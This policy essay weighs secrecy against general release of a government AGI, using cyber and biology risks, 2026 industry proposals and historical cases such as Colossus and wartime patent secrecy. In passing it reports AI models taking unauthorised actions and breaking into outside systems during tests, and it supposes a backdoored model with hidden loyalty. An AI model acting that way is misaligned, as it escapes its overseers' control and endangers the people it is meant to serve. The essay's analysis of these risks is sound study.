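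Neither the quiet September nor the noisy October is conclusive. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had spent months repairing important software with Mythos, so we can't infer from September what a leak in April would have done. Many of October's disclosures were of flaws that people were already fixing, so they partly reflect defenders' work. When an open-weight model ends a head start, attackers gain a new tool, but so do the defenders whom the list had left out. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, safeguards on closed models prevented it from using them to respond, so it used a GLM model instead, according to @IT.

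### Why biological weapons are different

A head start works for software because a fix can reach a billion machines within days. Protecting people from a disease takes far longer. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December, after trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. The doses then had to be made and injected. This process was exceptionally fast, and it protected people against only one virus.

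Vaccine developers would also have to guess in advance which of many possible viruses somebody might make, whereas a security team can search its own code for flaws before an attack. The formula hardly applies to people's vulnerability to disease, but it gives a sense of the problem. If defenders needed ten years to halve that vulnerability, a lead of six and a half months would leave about 97% of it in place, even with c at 0.9.

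Open-weight models don't seem to be much further behind in biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind two leading American models on both cyber and biology tasks, and that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given. So delaying public access to a model's biological abilities for a few months would slow legitimate researchers and add very little safety, unless somebody used those months to build a defence that didn't depend on the model.

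Such defences exist, but most take years to put in place. Governments can have DNA suppliers check their orders, monitor sewage for new diseases, stockpile masks and improve the ventilation of public buildings. A programme could speed this up by giving biologists early access to its AGI, but they would need a much longer head start than software companies. Even an AGI can't shorten a clinical trial by much if researchers have to wait to see whether people fall ill.

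An attack on a computer can consist entirely of code, but a biological weapon has to be made in a laboratory by people with materials and practical skill, which gives defenders an advantage. @IT mentions the argument that the practical barriers to biological and nuclear weapons are far higher than those to software attacks, which is a good reason not to treat every capable biology model as a weapon. The argument is less reassuring about an AGI, which could explain to a novice why an experiment had failed and what to try next. If it could do that well enough, the remaining barriers would be the equipment and the DNA, which governments can control even after the weights are public.

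## General release and the cost of secrecy

Every month that a programme restricts its AGI, society loses some benefits, mostly things that people without access would have invented or repaired. Officials can't easily see these losses, whereas they would hear about an attack at once. Supporters of general release make three claims: most of the value of a general-purpose technology comes from uses its makers didn't foresee, outsiders find faults that insiders miss, and wide access stops a few people from becoming too powerful. These claims don't support hosted access and open weights equally well.

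### Uses nobody planned

Economists call a technology general-purpose if most industries can use it and people keep finding new applications for it, as they did with electricity. Chessen and Martell expect AGI to be general-purpose. They follow the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a country's technological power depends mainly on how well it spreads a technology through its economy. Agricultural extension offices have long advised American farmers on new methods, and Chessen and Martell want a similar service to help small businesses adopt AI.

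The argument for general release depends on knowledge that only users have. A programme's staff would think of drug design and logistics, but not of an oyster farmer who wants to know why her stock dies every third summer. With access to a model, she could ask it herself in an evening. Zuckerberg (2026), in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, a Wall Street Journal article, cites the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop and believed that people could fly. Telephone companies' reliance on GPS clocks is better evidence, because economists have estimated the value of this unplanned use.

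But developers can't foresee the harmful uses either. Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained Mythos 5 for its work on virus shells, for example. Nobody can be sure that releasing a model is safe without knowing what it will be good for. This is a much stronger objection to open weights than to hosted access, because a host can block a harmful use after somebody discovers it.

The oyster farmer would do just as well with hosted access, but other users might not. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from 25 companies and other organisations, argues that customers need to control their own data, adapt models to their work and avoid depending on one supplier. A hospital that couldn't legally send patient records to a defence department's computers would get little from a hosted AGI. Open weights therefore add some value, though nobody has measured how much. A weaker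 open model might be enough for many of these customers.

### Faults that outsiders find

Open-source programmers have long argued that software is safer when anyone can read its code, and the Nvidia letter's signatories apply this to AI. They write that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while many independent researchers could examine an open model and develop safeguards for it. Outsiders found important faults in two models in 2026, when Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards and Britain's AISI reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5. But Anthropic didn't publish either model's weights, so these cases support outside testing, which hosted access allows.

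Researchers with the weights could also look for faults they might never find just by questioning the model. A model with a hidden loyalty to its commanders might behave perfectly until a particular situation triggered that loyalty. Researchers could examine the model's internal activity, or retrain it to see whether hidden behaviour appeared, though these methods are still unreliable. The programme could give the weights to several independent laboratories without releasing them to everyone.

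Somebody then has to fix the flaws that outsiders find. Anthropic could train one new filter and change Fable for all its users. A developer that has published weights can offer a better version, but it can't replace the copies that people already have. The letter's signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The comparison with open-source software is also weakest here. A company usually wants to fix a hole in its own web server because the hole endangers the company, whereas a missing safeguard in a model endangers other people. A criminal may even have downloaded the model because it lacks that safeguard.

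In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Dario Amodei disputes the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where defence takes years. In Meta's August essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg predicts that widely available models will make computers more secure, but he is less confident about biology. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and he would change strategy if harmful examples began to appear. That policy is reasonable for a hosted model, but with open weights, the first harmful example might involve a model that nobody could withdraw.

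### A check on the power of a few

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when he was wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. In the Meta essay he applies the same reasoning to businesses and governments, and concludes that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. A military-led programme that never released its AGI would be taking that course, and a government could also use the model against its own citizens.

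One objection is that access to AI doesn't give users control over it. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* makes this argument about personal agents from Meta, one of the world's largest platforms. The problem would be worse with a military host. A journalist investigating the defence department would be using the department's own computers, and the department could read her questions or close her account. General release through hosted access would therefore do little to check the government that ran the service. Open weights or a choice of independent hosts would do more.

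Differences in computing power also limit how far access to the same model can make people equal. In a lawsuit, a side that can afford to run only one copy is at a disadvantage against a side that runs ten thousand. Zuckerberg relies on this inequality when he discusses crime, because he expects the police and other defenders to get more intelligence from the same models by running them on more computers. He may be right, but governments would then have the same advantage over citizens. He would offer free versions to billions of people and auction extra computing power, which would give everyone some access but still leave them unequal.

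He also acknowledges that an AI able to improve itself could become more powerful than everyone else combined, using only a fraction of the world's computers. He replies that several laboratories might reach that point at about the same time, and that companies should devote most of their computing to people's own goals. A single national programme would, by design, rule out having several laboratories.

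Platformer objects that Zuckerberg treats AI safety as a question of who has power, when developers may be unable to control the systems. If they can't, distributing the systems more widely adds to the danger. Zuckerberg replies that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so billions of satisfied users would show that developers had solved the control problem. But satisfied users wouldn't show this, because a user can tell whether an agent booked the right flight but not whether it would behave well with access to a power grid.

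The argument about power is still the best of the three against a permanent military monopoly. It supports keeping several developers in business at least as strongly as it supports publishing model weights, and competition carries less risk that a dangerous model will spread and become impossible to recall.

### The positions of July 2026

The argument became urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights. American officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Within about two weeks, the heads of four large companies had proposed or backed competing plans.

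In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body to test frontier models. The others followed between July 24 and July 28, though Zuckerberg did not set out his detailed proposals until his August essay.

| Who | Before a frontier model's release | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A review of up to 30 days, voluntary at first and later compulsory for the US market | Could face the same tests as closed models |
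| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, with the letter's other signatories | No "premature restrictions" on open models | Government should encourage them |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Compulsory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks | No ban, but the same tests |
| Zuckerberg, Meta (August essay) | Government gets unfinished versions during training, with no fixed review period | Meta will publish some, and the US should not restrict foreign ones |

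Hassabis modelled his proposed watchdog on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers fund and the government oversees. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. A model would count as frontier-class if it scored high enough on a set of benchmarks, and other models, such as those from universities, would be exempt. The watchdog could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted it running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

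The plan's weakness is that the largest developers would fund the body and help write its first tests, so they might favour tests that they could pass more easily than newcomers. Hassabis wants the body to develop its own secret tests eventually, which would help. The plan still drew rare public praise from across the industry, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

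Huang promoted the letter in what Fortune (2026) called his first post on X. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, so it benefits when more people run them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. Axios later listed Google and OpenAI among the companies Huang had persuaded to sign. These commercial interests don't make the letter wrong, and Anthropic has the opposite interest because open models compete with the access it sells.

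Amodei wrote partly to deny that Anthropic wanted a ban. He argued that a rule against American businesses using Chinese open models would protect Anthropic from competition but wouldn't stop criminals. He considers open models potentially riskier than closed ones, but wants tests to settle the matter. The tests would have to be global to work, since a Chinese developer could otherwise release a model that an American one couldn't. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it would also be a victim.

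He is more afraid of an authoritarian government having the best model. He writes that the most dangerous model may be one that developers train in secret and give only to China's army and security ministry. Testing before public release would not cover such a model. Hassabis's compulsory review might not cover an American military AGI either, since it applies to models that developers want to deploy in the US market.

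Zuckerberg's position is less absolute than his slogans. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). A year later, in the Meta essay, he promised to resume publishing "some" models. He also accepts that the government might have a temporary advantage with new systems while it repairs important software. But he objects to a fixed delay for everyone else, because he thinks even a month could be enough for American companies to lose their lead.

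Altman supported open models but also told the White House that the government should have tools to slow development. According to Axios, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories signed a petition on July 28 asking for such tools. None of the four plans would permanently keep the best models from the public, so a programme meant to do so would have little support in the industry's proposals.

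### ENIAC and Colossus

The US Army paid the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering to build ENIAC, a general-purpose electronic computer for calculating how to aim artillery. Work began in secret in 1943, and the public first saw the machine in February 1946. One of its first large jobs was a secret simulation for the hydrogen bomb, and the army could publicise the computer without revealing that calculation. The comparison is rough, but an AGI programme could likewise offer a model to the public without publishing the questions that its own staff ask.

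Interest in the new machines was so strong that the school ran an eight-week course on them that summer, funded by the army and navy. It invited 28 engineers and mathematicians rather than releasing the information generally. Twelve came from the armed forces' laboratories and offices, and others came from companies such as General Electric and from two British universities. The teachers preferred to discuss EDVAC, the planned successor to ENIAC, because they considered ENIAC's design obsolete. The students petitioned to see ENIAC, which already worked, and got extra lectures on it.

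Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge University arrived in time for only the last two weeks of the lectures, then went home and built a computer called EDSAC. James Pendergrass, a navy codebreaker, came back convinced that the navy needed a general-purpose computer, and it ordered one. The military had paid to teach outsiders and ended up with a better tool for codebreaking, some of its most secret work. By 1948 anyone could read the published lectures.

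This openness had costs. The army's liaison officer had circulated notes on EDVAC's design in 1945, and army lawyers later decided that this counted as publication, so the designers couldn't patent those ideas. Foreign engineers could also read the published work, and the Soviet Union had a stored-program computer by 1951. It isn't clear how much Soviet engineers learned from American publications.

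Britain had an electronic computer before ENIAC. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, led the team that built Colossus, which from early 1944 helped codebreakers at Bletchley Park read messages between senior German commanders. The first machine had about 1,600 electronic valves, and many engineers then doubted that so many could work together reliably. After the war the government dismantled most of the machines and forbade their builders to discuss them. Flowers reportedly asked the Bank of England for a loan to build a similar machine, but the bank refused because it didn't believe the machine could work, and he wasn't allowed to say that he had already built several.

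The government first released information about Colossus in 1975, but only a handful of photographs and a short statement, according to the BBC's *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*. It also let the computer scientist Brian Randell interview the designers. In *Colossus at 80*, Randell recalls presenting his paper at Los Alamos in June 1976. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two main designers, was in the audience. The government withheld a detailed technical report until 2000.

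The dates don't support the claim that secrecy deprived Britain of a computer industry. A team at Manchester University ran the first program stored in a computer's electronic memory in June 1948, and EDSAC was working by May 1949. A contributor to the hobbyist forum thread *Colossus* argues that Britain had enough trained people to succeed despite the secrecy. Max Newman, who founded the Manchester laboratory, had led the codebreaking section that used Colossus. He couldn't describe the wartime machine, but he knew that large electronic computers worked. British computer companies fell behind later, when American companies had more money and a much larger home market.

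British researchers also benefited from American openness, since Cambridge and Manchester both sent people to the Moore School. An AGI programme might similarly keep its own work secret while learning from everyone else's. It would lose that advantage if it absorbed the laboratories that publish.

Britain had a reason to keep Colossus secret after the war. Governments that learned how it had broken the German cipher might have stopped using similar cipher machines. Outsiders can't say how much intelligence the secrecy preserved. It most clearly hurt Flowers, who went without credit for decades, and engineers who had to rediscover what his team knew about making valves reliable.

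### Public-key cryptography

British intelligence kept a mathematical discovery secret, and outsiders rediscovered it within a few years. For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. A recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep secret a different key for unlocking them. Ellis couldn't find a practical way to do it.

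Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found one in 1973. The recipient chooses two very large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes only their product:

N = p × q

Anyone can use N to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the primes p and q. A computer can multiply p and q in an instant, but no method known at the time could recover them from N in a practical amount of time. In 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson found another method, which lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear.

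GCHQ made little use of the discoveries, partly because the calculations were slow on the computers of the day. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, along with a method like Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a scheme close to Cocks's the following year. GCHQ revealed its earlier work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

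The academics also saw that the same mathematics can produce a digital signature, which proves who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. People now rely on such signatures whenever they install a software update or visit a secure website. GCHQ apparently missed this use. Its job was to protect official messages, so it had less reason to think about shops and customers who had never met.

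The history of public-key cryptography is good evidence that a technology can have unforeseen uses, but weaker evidence that secrecy does much harm. Outside researchers discovered the idea about six years after GCHQ did, and a practical method less than four years after GCHQ had one. The technology didn't reach ordinary shoppers until the 1990s, so GCHQ's secrecy probably delayed them by very little. Publication also made work harder for agencies that read foreign messages. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing in a private capacity, warned a professional society that publishing such research might break arms export law. The researchers presented their work anyway.

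### American patents held secret in the Second World War

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies thousands of inventions, so it comes closer to showing what would have happened without secrecy than a story about one machine or discovery can. From July 1940 the US patent office could order applicants to keep an invention secret, and by the end of the war it had issued about 11,200 such orders, on roughly one application in 25. The subjects included radar, synthetic rubber and cryptography. At the end of November 1945 the government cancelled nearly all the orders at once.

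That mass cancellation gave Gross his method. He couldn't simply compare secret patents with public ones, because officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy. But an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from 1945 stayed secret for months. He therefore checked whether secret patents did worse, relative to public patents from the same year and technical field, when the secrecy had lasted longer. If C is the share of patents that later patents cited, the comparison is:

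(C secret, 1945 − C public, 1945) − (C secret, 1940 − C public, 1940)

Gross used later citations to measure whether inventors built on secret patents. Among companies and inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. He found no such pattern among applications that officials had considered for secrecy but left public, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference.

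He found no detectable effect for companies with contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of the government's wartime research. Contractors could ask permission to share their inventions with military suppliers, so secrecy didn't completely cut off their work. This suggests that in an AGI programme, companies on the partner list would suffer least from secrecy and might not notice its effects on other companies.

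Companies with a high share of secret patent applications in a field were also less likely to patent in that field after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government research contracts. These companies may have stopped inventing in those fields or only stopped filing patents. Gross thinks the first is more likely, because large companies would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets.

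To see whether secrecy kept products off the market, he searched catalogues from the chemical company Du Pont for technical words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the words from ordinary patents appeared. Almost none of the words from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946, but the difference had disappeared by 1949. Citations also recovered, since patents kept secret longer lost them mainly from inventions filed three or four years later. Inventors seem to have missed a generation of follow-on work without forgetting the original ideas.

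The orders achieved their purpose. New technical words from secret patents became much more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the orders ended. Gross measures some of the harm the policy did, but nobody has made a comparable estimate of what it denied to Germany and Japan, so his work doesn't show that the policy was a mistake.

Any one of four agencies could have an invention placed under a secrecy order, but all four had to agree before the patent office lifted it, which could take two to six months. An official at the time wrote that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave an order in place. Records from one agency list 4,837 orders and only 311 cancellations. An AGI programme that required every department to approve a release would probably end up with the same imbalance.

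Gross can't count citations from before 1947, when the patent office began printing them, although his comparison of patents from the same year should limit the distortion. He also can't say how much invention the country lost overall. The fields with the most secrecy grew quickly both before and after the war.

### Limits of the historical cases

Historians write about Colossus and public-key cryptography because computers and encryption became important. A fair test of whether secrecy harms the public would include secret projects that failed and whose secrecy did no harm. It would also include secrets that prevented a disaster, but a government often can't prove that it prevented one, and some of those secrets have never been disclosed. Gross largely avoids this selection problem because wartime officials chose his cases before anyone knew which inventions would succeed.

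Copying one of these technologies was not enough to cause mass harm. A reader of the Moore School lectures still had to raise money, buy thousands of valves and spend years building a computer. Publishing the lectures was closer to publishing an AGI's training methods than to publishing its weights, which anyone with enough chips could run the same day. Criminals did benefit from public-key cryptography, but it protects messages and can't be used to design a virus.

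Gross's study leaves out the most dangerous inventions of the period. He excluded Manhattan Project patents because the government had exempted them from the mass cancellation of secrecy orders in 1945, so we can't use his results to estimate how much harm publishing them early would have done.
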